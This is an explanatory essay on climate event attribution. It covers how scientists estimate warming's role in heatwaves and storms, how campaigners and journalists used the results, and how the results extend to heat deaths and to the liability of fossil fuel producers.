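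They tested how well several sets of models described the region's heat extremes. Only one of three models from a project designed for event attribution was good enough to use, compared with eighteen from a larger international collection. Combining models and observations, they concluded that warming had made the heatwave at least 150 times more likely and about 2°C hotter. If warming since the late nineteenth century reached 2°C, up from 1.2°C in 2021, a once-in-1,000-years heatwave would be another degree hotter.

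A risk ratio of at least 150 means a FAR above 99%, although warming contributed only about 2°C of the heat. It also implies that such heat would have occurred less than once in 150,000 years without warming. Philip and colleagues gave only a lower bound, as Wehner did for the Texas summer of 2011.

### Two answers about the Russian heatwave of 2010

Western Russia had by far its warmest July on record in 2010, and the following year two groups of scientists appeared to disagree about why. Randall Dole and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration concluded that the heatwave was "mainly due to natural internal atmospheric variability". Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou, at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, estimated an 80% probability that the July record would not have occurred without climate warming, and they believed this contradicted the other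 group's result. Carbon Brief's *New Russian heatwave study solves climate conundrum* quotes both findings.

Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, showed that Dole's group and Rahmstorf and Coumou could both be right. They ran thousands of simulations, half with the climate of the 1960s and half with that of the 2000s. According to the team's summary, *First results from weatherathome experiment*, the size of the heatwave was mainly natural, but human-caused warming had made a heatwave of that size three to four times as likely. Dole's group had asked how much of the heat was due to warming, while Rahmstorf and Coumou had asked how much warming had raised the chance of a record. Their 80% is a FAR, equivalent to a fivefold increase in that chance.

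Both answers can be true because extreme values become rare so quickly that a small shift in the average can make them several times as common. Suppose, with invented figures, that July temperatures in some region follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, and that one July is 6°C above the old average. Warming has raised the average by 0.8°C, which is 13% of the 6°C, so someone asking about intensity would call the heatwave mainly natural. But a July that hot would have come once in about 740 years under the old climate and now comes once in about 215. Warming has made it nearly three and a half times as likely, a FAR of 0.71.

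The same change can be described as making an event "three times as likely" or "0.8°C hotter", and both figures are equally correct. The first sounds much larger than the second, so a campaigner or a sceptic can choose the figure that suits their case without saying anything false. World Weather Attribution (WWA) generally tries to estimate both.

### The storyline method

Studies of probability work best for heat, which follows fairly directly from a warmer atmosphere. Storms and droughts also depend on air circulation, such as where storm tracks run and how long an area of high pressure stays in place. Models give different projections of how warming will change these patterns. When researchers include that uncertainty, they often find no detectable effect, even where the physics gives good reason to expect one.

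Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Shepherd argued in 2015 for a different method in such cases, which Shepherd calls the storyline approach. Researchers take the weather pattern as given and ask how warmer air and sea changed its effects. Using this approach, one researcher simulated Hurricane Sandy and found that it would have been slightly weaker in the conditions of 1900 and substantially stronger in those of 2100. Shepherd compares the method to an accident investigation, where several things usually went wrong and the investigator examines the part each one played.

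Shepherd also shows how the two methods fit together. If an extreme event E needs a particular weather pattern D, then

P(E) = P(D) × P(E given D)

A storyline study estimates how warming changed the chance that a given weather pattern causes an extreme event, and usually assumes that the pattern is as common as before. Suppose a storm pattern used to occur in one year out of ten, and warming has doubled the chance that it causes a flood, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10. If the pattern is as common as before, floods are twice as likely. But if warming has also made the pattern half as common, the chance of a flood in any year has not changed. The storyline study would be correct about how warming affected this storm, but could mislead a town that wanted to know how many floods to expect.

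Warmer air can hold more moisture, but changes in atmospheric circulation can outweigh that effect on rainfall. Otto (2017), in *Attribution of Weather and Climate Events*, cites a study which found that climate change had made extreme spring rainfall in the United Kingdom less likely.

The storyline method has another possible flaw. An extreme event needs unusually favourable conditions, so almost any change to them, including cooler seas, may weaken it in a simulation. Van Oldenborgh and his co-authors consider this a serious risk in studies that reproduce one event in detail. Shepherd answers that researchers can guard against it by also simulating the opposite change. If a warmer sea strengthens a storm and a cooler one weakens it, the weakening is not just an effect of disturbing the simulation.

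Supporters of storylines say that the probability method produces too many false negatives, in which scientists report that warming had no influence on an event when it did. They think that since warming is an established fact, scientists should start from its known physical effects rather than from the assumption that it had none. Critics answer that storylines can lead scientists to blame warming for events it did not make more likely, which is a false positive.

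Which error is worse depends on who will use the result. An engineer who wrongly assumes that warming has no effect may build a flood wall too low, while a campaigner who wrongly blames warming for a flood gives opponents an easy target. Hansen got into trouble over a claim about the 1988 drought that he never even made. Shepherd's separation of the two terms helps because it lets scientists state what they know about a storm's rainfall while admitting that they know little about how often such storms will come. According to Tandon, the dispute has cooled and many researchers now use both methods.

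Leach and his colleagues combined elements of both approaches for the 2021 heatwave. They ran a weather forecasting model from different start dates, three days to several months before the peak. The later runs closely reproduce the actual weather, as in a storyline study, and the earlier ones let it vary, as in a probability study. They estimated that climate change had made the heatwave 1.3°C hotter and eight times as likely, compared with about 2°C and at least 150 times in WWA's analysis. Both results support the claim that warming made the heatwave much more likely, but only WWA's supports the claim that it would have been virtually impossible without warming. A careful campaigner would therefore avoid relying on the second claim.

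Storyline studies do not always produce smaller estimates. One led by Linda van Garderen concluded that the 2003 and 2010 heatwaves would have been 2.5 to 4°C cooler without climate change. That is a substantial contribution to the 2010 Russian heatwave, although the comparison with Otto's team is inexact because Otto's team used the 1960s as its baseline. The team's reconciliation explained how the two earlier studies could both be right, but it did not settle how much of the heat was due to warming.

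### Objections to attribution studies

Tandon reports that climate change made about three-quarters of the extremes that scientists have studied more likely or more severe. The same share may not hold for all extreme weather, because researchers study events that happened, and people mostly ask about warming when they already suspect it. For example, England occasionally had spring snowmelt floods up to 1947 but has had none recently, so researchers have had no new flood to study and report that such floods have become rarer. Van Oldenborgh and his co-authors fully accept this criticism. They argue that each study can still give an unbiased answer about its own event, but that scientists need other methods to measure how extremes are changing worldwide.

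WWA has published results that are of little use to campaigners. In 2021 it found that climate change had played "no more than a small part" in a food crisis in Madagascar, and that the main causes were poverty, poor infrastructure and dependence on rain-fed farming. This is some evidence that the group's hope of increasing support for emissions cuts doesn't always determine its findings, but its choice of which events to study is still biased.

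Researchers also have considerable freedom in how they define an event. Averaging over a large area and a long period smooths out natural variability but leaves the warming trend, which raises the risk ratio. The 2003 heatwave has a higher ratio when researchers average over Europe and the whole summer, as Stott and his co-authors did, than when they examine the ten hottest days in the places that suffered most. Otto notes that warming can make a heatwave ten times as likely when researchers measure it by temperature, but have only a very small effect when they measure the same heatwave by heat stress on the human body. In an East African example, the estimated change in risk differed almost tenfold depending on whether researchers simulated a single year or a decade.

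WWA chooses the event definition closest to the question that affected people are asking, and states it clearly. This makes it harder to pick a convenient definition, but not impossible, because several may be reasonable. A result is more trustworthy when the researchers have tried other definitions, as Philip and colleagues did with longer heatwaves. Comparisons of risk ratios are less reliable when the studies defined their events differently.

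Critics of rapid studies complain that the results reach newspapers before other scientists have reviewed them. WWA replies that its method has been peer reviewed and that it often submits full papers later. The first analysis of the 2021 heatwave relied partly on forecast data, and when Philip and colleagues replaced these with final data, the differences were too small to affect the results. Before Hurricane Florence reached land in 2018, a different research team published estimates of climate change's effect on the storm. It later admitted that flaws in its simulations of a world without warming had exaggerated that effect. The National Academies recommended in July 2026 that organisations producing routine rapid studies have them peer reviewed periodically. That seems a fair compromise, since reviewing each study before release would defeat the purpose of working quickly.

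Attribution is hardest in poor countries. WWA uses thresholds that favor disasters affecting very many people, often in places with few weather stations. When it studied the 2022 drought in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, it could not find an effect of climate change on the rainfall. Otto, one of the scientists involved, said that the data might be poor, the team might have chosen the wrong measures, or there might be no effect, and that the team could not tell which.

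The Met Office's *The science of linking climate change to extreme weather events* explains that many developing countries also lack the resources, tools and training to do attribution studies, so scientists from richer countries often analyse regions they do not know well. Local experts can help define the event, as they did in the Ethiopian study, but they cannot replace missing rainfall measurements. More weather stations would help future studies, but their records will take decades to become long enough.

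### Which events scientists can attribute best

After reviewing the field for 18 months, the National Academies' committee ranked types of weather event by how confidently scientists can attribute a specific one to climate change. The table is based on the summary in VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather*.

| Confidence | Type of event |
|---|---|
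| Highest | Extreme heat |
| High | Extreme cold, heavy rain over large areas |
| Middle | Drought, tropical cyclones, wildfire |
| Lower | Extreme snow and ice, large storms outside the tropics |
| Lowest | Severe thunderstorms and similar local storms |

The order mostly reflects how directly an event depends on temperature and how well global models can simulate it.

Accounts of the middle group differ. Eos' *We're Getting Better at Knowing When Climate Change Is to Blame* reports that scientists still have low confidence in attributing specific hurricanes and wildfires. Smiley and colleagues, who served on the committee, describe confidence as relatively high for tropical cyclones and for droughts in some regions. The accounts may differ partly because they refer to different features of a hurricane. Smiley and colleagues' main example is Harvey's rainfall, for which studies using different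 methods reached broadly consistent results. Warmer air and water increase a storm's rainfall more directly than they affect its formation or path.

The committee also compared its confidence in attributing specific events with scientists' general understanding of how climate change affects events of that type. The general understanding was stronger for every type in the ranking, including extreme heat.

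## How campaigners and journalists took up present damage

Campaigners were using present damage in their arguments before scientists could attribute most of it to climate change. Their first famous example was Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005. Stott and his co-authors had published their study of the European heatwave less than a year earlier, but their method suited a summer's average temperature, and nobody had a comparable method for a single hurricane.

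### Hurricane Katrina and An Inconvenient Truth

Days after Hurricane Katrina, the climate scientists Rahmstorf, Mann and colleagues wrote on the blog RealClimate that attributing any single event to warming was "fundamentally impossible". Like Hansen, they compared warming to loaded dice, and they thought warming was probably making hurricanes more destructive, because warm water supplies their energy. But they thought Katrina's cause mattered little in practice, and wanted people to discuss how much worse hurricanes might become.

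Former vice-president Al Gore initially used Katrina in much the same way. In November 2005 he wrote in *The Time to Act Is Now*, "Unless we act quickly, this suffering will be but a beginning." *Did global warming cause Hurricane Katrina?* (Cook, 2007) reproduces the passage about the storm from his 2006 film, *An Inconvenient Truth*. Gore explains that Katrina was weak when it crossed Florida, then grew over the warm Gulf of Mexico, and that wind speed and moisture increase with water temperature. He never says that global warming caused the hurricane, but he has just told the audience that warmer oceans cause stronger storms, and the film's poster showed a hurricane rising from factory chimneys.

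The British government sent the film to state secondary schools, and a school governor went to court to stop it. In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills*, the judge (Burton, 2007) allowed schools to show it as long as teachers received guidance notes. Relying on the government's expert witness, the same Peter Stott, he accepted that the film's account of the causes and likely effects of climate change was "broadly accurate". But he listed nine "errors" (his quotation marks). One was Gore's claim that global warming caused Katrina, which both sides agreed had too little evidence to support it.

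Schmidt and Mann (2007) replied in *Convenient Untruths* that Gore had said no such thing. They are right about his words, but Burton described what many viewers would probably conclude. Newspaper readers in 1988 similarly concluded that Hansen had blamed the drought on greenhouse gases.

Six of the nine points concerned damage that Gore presented as already happening: Katrina, the snows of Kilimanjaro, the shrinking of Lake Chad, drowned polar bears, bleached coral and the evacuation of Pacific islands. Schmidt and Mann defended these claims, conceding only that Gore might have used the wrong tense for the islands. Still, his weakest claims were mostly about particular losses, while Burton accepted the film's general claims that people were warming the planet and that the effects would be serious. Some projections were weak too. Burton called the scenes of cities under seven metres of water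 "distinctly alarmist" because Greenland's ice would take millennia to melt.

Scientists have since simulated Katrina in a climate without human influence. They found that warming had increased its rainfall but not its wind speed, so Gore was right about the moisture and apparently wrong about the wind.

### "Connect the Dots" and Hurricane Sandy

In *The End of Nature*, Bill McKibben had described a loss without pointing to particular victims. By 2012 he was leading an international campaign, 350.org, whose supporters could point to many. That March, in *The most important alarm ever heard*, McKibben (2012) asked them to "connect the dots" between disasters, a connection he said most people could not see because the world is so big. On 5 May they held up large dots in places that extreme weather had damaged. 350.org's *The World "Connects the Dots" Between Extreme Weather & Climate Change*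 (2012) reported over 1,000 events in more than 100 countries. In Vermont, people unfurled a banner where Hurricane Irene had swept away a covered bridge. In Pakistan, women stood in front of the makeshift shelter where they had lived since the floods of 2010.

McKibben called the day a witness to "the destruction global warming is already causing", and said that each tragedy was part of a pattern. The IPCC's special report on extreme weather, published in full that March, supported some of this. The panel judged it likely that people had made the hottest days hotter, and had medium confidence that they had made heavy rain more intense. It had low confidence in any human effect on hurricanes, and could not say whether floods had become larger or smaller worldwide. The report therefore gave good support to McKibben's claim of a pattern for heat, but not for the flooded bridge or the Pakistani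 shelter.

Some local groups went further. High school students in Texas linked climate change to tornadoes, a connection that Mongabay's *Thousands worldwide to connect the dots between climate change and extreme weather* (2012) noted scientists were only beginning to explore. In Lebanon, more than 1,000 students used their dots as bicycle wheels to protest air pollution, which had little to do with extreme weather.

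Journalists were slower to make the connection. In the week before Hurricane Sandy reached the United States that October, major newspapers ran at least 94 stories that mentioned it, none of which mentioned climate change. Society of Environmental Journalists' *'Frankenstorm' Newspaper Coverage Ignores Connection To Climate Change* (2012) quotes this count from the campaigning website Climate Progress. Many of these stories were presumably about the storm's path and how to prepare for it.

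The silence about climate change ended after the storm flooded Lower Manhattan. "It's called climate change, folks," the presenter Chuck Todd told his viewers, according to BuzzFeed's *News Coverage on Climate Change in Reference to Obama or Romney*. Bloomberg Businessweek printed "It's Global Warming, Stupid" in capitals on its cover. The article inside was more careful. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Bloomberg Businessweek's Cover* (2012) includes a passage from it in which the environmental scientist Jonathan Foley says that such a storm could have happened without climate change, but that climate change made this one stronger. Another contributor compares warming to a baseball player's steroids, which can't explain any one home run but helped him hit more.

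Curtis Brainard argued in the Columbia Journalism Review that warming was only a minor factor in Sandy's destruction, and complained that the cover distracted people from the homes and businesses New Yorkers kept building on the waterfront. He still forgave the magazine, because the presidential candidates and the press had hardly mentioned climate change all year. In 2012, the best-supported link between warming and the damage was sea level. The water at the southern tip of Manhattan stood about a foot higher than a century earlier, partly because the land is sinking, so the flood started higher. Foley's claim about the storm's strength was more speculative at the time, though the later storyline study of Sandy supported it.

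Hurricane Sandy seems to have had a lasting effect on how often local newspapers covered climate change. Werner, in *Framing Climate Change in Local News Before and After Hurricane Sandy*, analysed 408 climate change articles from four newspapers serving the worst-hit areas and found that the papers covered the subject more often in the year after the storm than in the year before.

### Attribution while the event is still news

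World Weather Attribution (WWA) set out to tell reporters whether climate change had influenced an extreme weather event while they were still covering it. Earlier studies had usually come too late, which WWA's *10 years of rapidly disentangling drivers of extreme weather disasters* describes as a missed chance to link people's experience of the weather to climate change.

The group says it began in late 2014, slightly earlier than the date Tandon gives. In *WWA history* it lists the Guardian, the Daily Mail, CBS and the BBC among the outlets it has worked with, and claims to have helped "change the global conversation around climate change". The same page quotes Maarten van Aalst, who directed the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, saying that "we don't know" is also a valid finding.

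The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that World Weather Attribution (WWA) works fast to catch people's attention, and that a compelling story may win out over a well-supported one. Cato is right about the purpose, which WWA states openly, but speed did little harm to the analysis of the 2021 heatwave.

Climate Central, an American nonprofit that helped to found WWA, later removed the wait for temperature attributions. Since 2022 it has published the Climate Shift Index, a daily map that scores each place from −5 to 5. The score is based on the risk ratio of that day's temperature for the place and time of year. A score of 3 means warming has made the temperature at least three times as likely, and a negative score means warming has made it less likely. Climate Central also scores forecasts, so television weather presenters can mention climate change before the heat arrives.

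Scientists are most confident when attributing temperature, so the index has a sounder basis than the claims about Katrina or tornadoes. But it measures how much the odds have changed, not harm. In an invented example, warming has raised the average temperature by 1°C in two places where daily temperatures follow a bell curve. On a tropical coast, the standard deviation is 1°C, and a day 2°C above the old average has become about four and a half times as likely. Far inland, the standard deviation is 5°C, and even a day 10°C above the old average has become only about one and a half times as likely. The mild day on the coast would score 4, while the dangerous day inland would score 1. A campaigner who took the map to show where people suffer most would therefore misread it.

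Some scientists have changed their minds about attribution since Katrina. In 2005, Michael Mann was among those who wrote that attributing a single event to climate change was impossible. In *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change* (July 2026), he wrote that nothing "connects the dots" better than extreme weather made worse by climate change, and complained that the National Academies' committee had been too cautious. He argues that standard attribution studies almost certainly underestimate the effect of warming, because most models fail to simulate a summer pattern in which the jet stream gets stuck. The committee thought that scientists had not yet definitively linked this pattern to human emissions.

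### From study to headline

Attribution results lose some of their qualifications as people pass them on. WWA's estimates for the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave applied to a single day's heat over one area, and the researchers warned that they were unsure how rare such heat was. WWA's headline called the heat "virtually impossible" without human-caused climate change and left the caveats to the text below. The BBC and other outlets repeated the phrase in their own headlines. WWA estimated that the heatwave would have been only about 2°C cooler without warming, but someone who read only the headlines could easily think the weather would have been mild.

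The headlines on Carbon Brief's *Attribution* page, which go back to March 2024, often feature a single number. Climate change made a humid heatwave in West Africa "10 times more likely" and a downpour in Kerala "10% more intense". Because one figure measures likelihood and the other intensity, a reader can't tell from them which event warming affected more. According to another headline, climate change made the 2024 wildfires in the Pantanal, a South American wetland, 40% more intense, but WWA had found this for the hot, dry and windy weather that drove the fires, not for the fires themselves. Not every headline blames warming, and one attributes deadly rainfall in Afghanistan to El Niño.

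Campaign messages often leave out the comparison with a world without warming. WWA came close to doing the same when it reviewed the ten deadliest weather disasters since 2004. It found that climate change had intensified all ten, and summarised this as climate change "contributing to the deaths of at least 570,000 people". That figure is the total death toll of the disasters, so it includes everyone who would have died even if the disasters had been slightly weaker.

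Politicians sometimes blame climate change for extreme weather without citing a study. India's science minister, Harsh Vardhan, did so during the country's 2015 heatwave, which killed more than 2,000 people. Indian politicians and campaign groups often did the same in the press that year, and newspapers rarely mentioned attribution studies. Scientists who studied India's extreme weather of 2015 came to different conclusions about the role of warming.

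Clarke and Otto wrote their guide for journalists partly to prevent such errors. For each type of weather, it lists what a reporter can safely say when nobody has studied the event.

### How often news stories mention climate change

Attribution research has gone "from research journals to worldwide headlines" in ten years, according to Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026). But in the samples people have counted, most stories about extreme weather don't mention climate change. The figures for Hurricane Florence come from *Climate Scientists Are Linking Florence to Climate Change* (2018), by the American campaign group Public Citizen.

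| Event | Coverage counted | Share mentioning climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | 94 stories in major US newspapers in the week before landfall | 0% |
| Hurricane Florence, 2018 | Articles in the 50 largest US newspapers over eight days | 7.5% |
| Hurricane Florence, 2018 | Segments on major US broadcast networks over eight days | 4.3% |
| European heatwaves, 2019 | 2,447 articles on 20 news websites in four countries | 11% |

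The rows do not show a trend, because they cover different countries and types of weather. A low share is not always a failure, since some of the European articles gave advice on what to wear or reported how celebrities were coping. But the differences between outlets in 2019 are too large for such articles to explain. The share was 27% in Britain and 7% in France. The Guardian mentioned climate change in 62% of its articles on the heat and the Telegraph in 14%, while the Dutch paper De Telegraaf mentioned it in one of 92.

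The 267 European articles that did mention climate change were mostly accurate. Only 13 said or implied that climate change had caused the heatwave. Fifty cited one of WWA's two rapid studies, which suggests that publishing quickly was working. Scientists and their institutions supplied nearly three-quarters of the quotations about the link, compared with 10% from politicians and 5% from campaign groups. A quarter of the articles still warned that it is hard to connect a single event to climate change.

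Such warnings used to be far more common. In *How do journalists portray extreme events and climate change?*, Osaka, a climate reporter at the Washington Post, describes three phases. Until about 2012, American reporters routinely wrote that nobody could link a single event to climate change. They then covered attribution as a new and disputed science. Osaka and her colleagues examined newspaper coverage of the California drought of 2011 to 2017 and found that 22 of the 26 articles that discussed attribution at any length included disagreement or uncertainty. Osaka says most climate journalists now know about rapid studies, but conservative outlets almost never cover them. She adds that attribution alone no longer attracts many of the Post's readers.

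### Arguments that stayed in the future

Campaigners kept using projections after they took up present damage. 350.org is named after the 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air that Hansen and his colleagues had proposed as a safe upper limit. McKibben's email about connecting the dots also invited supporters to show what people could expect "if the crisis is left unchecked". Two months after the day of action, he published an article in Rolling Stone that relied almost entirely on a projection. He wrote that people could emit about 565 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide by the middle of the century and still keep warming below 2°C, but that the reserves of fossil fuel companies and producing countries held enough to emit 2,795 billion. This comparison did more than any flood or storm to launch the campaign to persuade universities and pension funds to sell their shares in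 fossil fuel companies.

McKibben's 565 billion tonnes is a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. Researchers can calculate one without attributing any disaster to climate change, because warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted. They take the warming left before the limit, subtract what other gases are likely to add, and divide by the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide.

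In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set another future limit when they promised to try to keep warming to 1.5°C. Small island states had demanded this under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". The limit is now less clearly in the future, because 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. One such year does not breach the limit, which refers to an average over decades.

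The school strikes also focused on future harm. Greta Thunberg began hers in August 2018, after a summer of heat and forest fires in Sweden, but demanded that the country cut its emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. Many students who joined her asked why they should study for a future that adults were destroying. At the United Nations in September 2019, Thunberg said that people were already suffering and dying. She also said that the carbon budget for a 67% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C had fallen from 420 billion tonnes at the start of 2018 to less than 350 billion.

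News coverage has also mixed the two kinds of argument. In 2019, 85% of articles that linked the European heatwaves to climate change included a general statement about the trend, for example that such heat could become more frequent. In its review of the ten deadliest disasters, WWA likewise warns that current policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by the end of the century.

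## From weather to deaths, costs and court cases

When Allen asked in 2003 whether anyone could sue over damage to the climate, he could at best have used event attribution to estimate how much warming had raised the odds of the flood outside his kitchen. To win damages, he would also have had to show how much of the harm was due to warming, and how much of the warming was due to the company he was suing. Impact attribution means estimating how many deaths or how much loss in an event resulted from human-caused warming, and source attribution means assigning a share of warming or damage to a particular emitter.

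### From extra degrees to extra deaths

Heat can kill by straining the heart and kidneys or worsening existing illnesses, so doctors rarely record it as the main cause on a death certificate. Epidemiologists instead estimate heat deaths by comparing how many people die in a city on days of different temperatures over many years. They use this comparison to draw an exposure-response curve, which gives the expected rise in deaths at each temperature.

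To estimate how many of a city's summer deaths are due to warming, researchers first use event attribution to find how many degrees warming has added there at that time of year. They subtract those degrees from each day's temperature to get a counterfactual summer. Then they use the curve relating temperature to deaths to find the expected deaths for both summers, and take the difference.

Suppose that twenty people die in a city on a summer day at the safest temperature, and that the curve gives 10% more deaths at 26°C, 30% more at 29°C, 55% more at 31°C and 100% more at 34°C. On a 29°C day, heat kills six people. If warming added 3°C, the day would have been 26°C without it and heat would have killed two, so four of the six deaths, or 67%, are due to warming. On a 34°C day, heat kills twenty people, and it would have killed eleven at 31°C. Warming accounts for nine deaths, more than twice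 as many as on the 29°C day, but only 45% of the heat deaths.

The first rapid study of this kind covered the European heatwave of 23 June to 2 July 2025. According to *First analysis to estimate number of heatwave deaths linked to climate change* (2025), a summary by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, warming made the heat 1 to 4°C hotter in twelve cities. The researchers estimated that the heat killed about 2,300 people, compared with 800 without warming, which means warming caused about 1,500 of the estimated deaths, or 65%.

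The same groups have since studied whole summers in 854 cities. For 2025, the Grantham Institute's *Summer heat deaths in 854 European cities more than tripled* (2025) gives 24,404 heat deaths, 68% of them due to warming. For the next summer, the hottest ever recorded in western Europe, Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026) estimated 50,391 heat deaths (95% interval 46,026 to 53,878) in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*. They attributed 32,619 of these (26,078 to 38,237), or 65%, to warming.

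The estimate of all heat deaths in 2026 has an interval of about ±8%, and the estimate of deaths due to warming has one of about ±19%. The second estimate also requires working out how hot the summer would have been without warming, which adds error. Barnes and colleagues say the share of deaths attributed to warming would probably change with a different attribution model.

As in the invented city, the share was lower in the worst heat. It fell to 57% between 17 June and 1 July 2026, when almost a third of the deaths occurred. It was highest, at around 80%, in Estonia, Bulgaria and Finland, which had fairly cool summers and few deaths. A campaigner who ranked countries by the percentage would wrongly emphasise countries where few people died.

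These figures are modelled estimates, not counts of recorded deaths. The Grantham Institute describes its own as expected deaths, because official records were not yet available. The curves it used are based on deaths between 1990 and 2019, so they may overstate the toll if people have since adapted to heat. Some governments now publish quick counts of extra deaths by subtracting the usual number of deaths from the actual number. Cecilia Keating of Carbon Brief reports that these came to 5,753 in Germany, 2,025 in France and 533 in the Netherlands for the worst week of June 2026. These counts use recorded deaths, but they include any increase from other causes and cannot separate the effect of warming from the rest of the heat. Beament (2026) writes in *European summer 'deadliest' for heatwaves* that the modelling has previously agreed with official figures.

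The share of heat deaths due to warming varies widely from place to place, even within one study. Keating describes a 2016 study that attributed to warming 506 of 735 heat deaths in Paris in the summer of 2003, but only 64 of 315 in London. Other studies put the share at 27% for a 2018 heatwave in Zurich and 11 to 15% for the 2021 heatwave in British Columbia.

The last of these figures conflicts with Allen's rule for dividing up damage. World Weather Attribution's (WWA's) risk ratio for the 2021 heatwave implies a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) above 99%, so the rule would attribute nearly all the deaths to warming, about seven times as many as the study of British Columbia did. The results differ because the FAR counts only heatwaves above a threshold, and so treats one just below it as harmless. WWA estimated that the same weather would have been about 2°C cooler without warming,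 which would still have been dangerously hot. For a single disaster, the lower figure is easier to defend because it compares the actual deaths with those expected in a slightly milder heatwave, rather than with zero deaths.

### Does blaming the climate let governments off?

In 2022 Emmanuel Raju, Emily Boyd and Friederike Otto objected to how people were using such results. Their paper, *Stop blaming the climate for disasters*, argued that a flood or heatwave becomes a disaster only when it reaches people who are exposed and vulnerable. Governments and landlords determine much of that exposure and vulnerability when they choose where to allow building, what housing to provide and whether to pay for warnings. Blaming the climate can let officials avoid some responsibility for these choices. That year, *Politics of attributing extreme events and disasters to climate change*, by Myanna Lahsen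 and Jesse Ribot, similarly warned that attention to the climate can push poverty and bad government off the political agenda.

Otto helped to found WWA, so this was partly a warning from inside the field. The critics' point was that a study can be right that warming added 3°C and still leave readers thinking that only cutting emissions would have saved anyone. They were not saying that attribution is false.

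The shares of blame for deaths can add up to more than 100%. Suppose that better housing and warnings halve the effect of heat in the invented city. On the day of 29°C, three people would die instead of six, so three lives would be saved. Removing the warming instead would save four, and doing both would save five. The separate savings add up to seven, more than the six who died, because some victims would have survived if either change had been made, and they are counted twice. The effects of dry soil and warming overlapped in the same way in the Russian heatwave of 2010.

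Researchers can therefore estimate the effects of hazard, exposure and vulnerability together, if they have the data. James Hurrell, who chaired the National Academies' 2026 committee, told Claims Journal that attributing an impact is "very complicated" because so much depends on things other than the weather. The work takes specialists in public health, economics and engineering as well as climate scientists. For Hurricane Sandy, one team combined a flood model with property damage estimates to find how much of the cost was due to human influence.

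The European heat studies account for vulnerability only in part. Their curves differ between cities and age groups, so vulnerability affects the totals. But the researchers keep each city's curve the same in the actual and counterfactual summers, so they cannot say how many lives a better warning system would have saved. The Grantham Institute did not examine how well prepared each city was, and LSHTM notes that the first rapid study did not account for local measures such as roofs painted white.

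Raju and Otto both co-wrote the 2026 study, which recommends adaptation alongside cuts in emissions, so these critics evidently think the work can be done responsibly. Their objection still applies to much of the publicity. For example, a co-author of the first rapid study says in LSHTM's summary that "climate change kills," which places no responsibility on a mayor who has no heat plan.

### From one company's emissions to its share of the damage

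Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so nobody can trace the heat in Portland to a particular oil well. Researchers instead remove one company's emissions from a climate model and see how much cooler the world becomes. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) extended this calculation to economic losses and concluded that science was "no longer an obstacle" to courts hearing climate liability claims.

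They started from a public database of emissions by the largest fossil fuel producers, known as carbon majors, which includes emissions from both producing the fuel and customers burning it. They ran a simple climate model more than a thousand times with different settings to estimate the effect of these emissions on global temperature. Chevron, for instance, was responsible for about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020. They then used 80 simulations from more detailed models to estimate how much global warming raised temperatures on the five hottest days of the year in each region.

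Callahan and Mankin's last step resembles the exposure-response curve, but the response is income. Past data suggest that each extra degree on the five hottest days reduces that year's economic growth by more than one percentage point in tropical regions and by much less in temperate ones. Income recovers after two or three years, and the calculation allows for this. They compared the economy with and without a company's emissions, repeating the calculation 10,000 times to get a range of losses.

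| Losses attributed to Chevron's emissions | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme heat worldwide, 1991–2020 | $1.98 trillion | $0.79 to 3.57 trillion |
| United States, 2012 | $28.8 billion | $4 to 61 billion |
| France, 2003 | $3 billion | $0.05 to 7.05 billion |
| Russia, 2010 | $2.8 billion | A gain of $0.99 billion to a loss of $7.69 billion |
| India, 1998 | $1.9 billion | $0.31 to 4.68 billion |

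The top of the range is about four and a half times the bottom for the world over thirty years, but about 140 times the bottom for France in 2003. For Russia in 2010, the range includes zero. Errors in the response of one region in one year tend to cancel out over many regions and years, but not in an estimate for a single event. This is a problem for plaintiffs, who usually sue over a particular injury in a particular place.

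Callahan and Mankin reply that civil courts need only decide what is more likely than not, a lower standard than the one scientists use. That standard makes it easier to show that Chevron's emissions caused some loss in Russia, since most of the range is on the loss side of zero, but it helps much less in deciding how much Chevron should pay.

In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) applied WWA's method to 213 heatwaves reported between 2000 and 2023, and divided the effect of warming among 180 carbon majors. These producers accounted for 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023, with half of that 0.67°C coming from 14 of them. Warming had made the typical heatwave of the 2010s 1.68°C hotter. The 14 largest producers contributed 0.47°C of that increase and the others 0.38°C. The study did not estimate losses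 from the heatwaves.

In the same study, according to Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms*, Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, although they made the average heatwave only 0.04°C hotter. Even the emissions of Elgaugol, the smallest emitter in the group, made 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely.

Ratios can be this large because some heatwaves had almost no chance of occurring in the old climate. Suppose a heatwave now comes once in 50 years but would have come once in ten billion years without warming. A company responsible for a thousandth of today's probability has added a chance of 1 in 50,000 a year. That is 200,000 times the original chance, but people in the heatwave would not notice the difference if the company had never existed, so the figures in degrees are a much better guide to a company's share of the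 harm.

The ratios are also very uncertain. Quilcaille and colleagues estimate that warming from all sources made 55 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, but the 95% interval runs from 7 to 158 heatwaves. For the American part of the 2021 heatwave, their central estimate of the risk ratio is over 10,000, but the lower bound is 7. Scientific American attributes the wide ranges for individual companies largely to the rarity of the most extreme heat.

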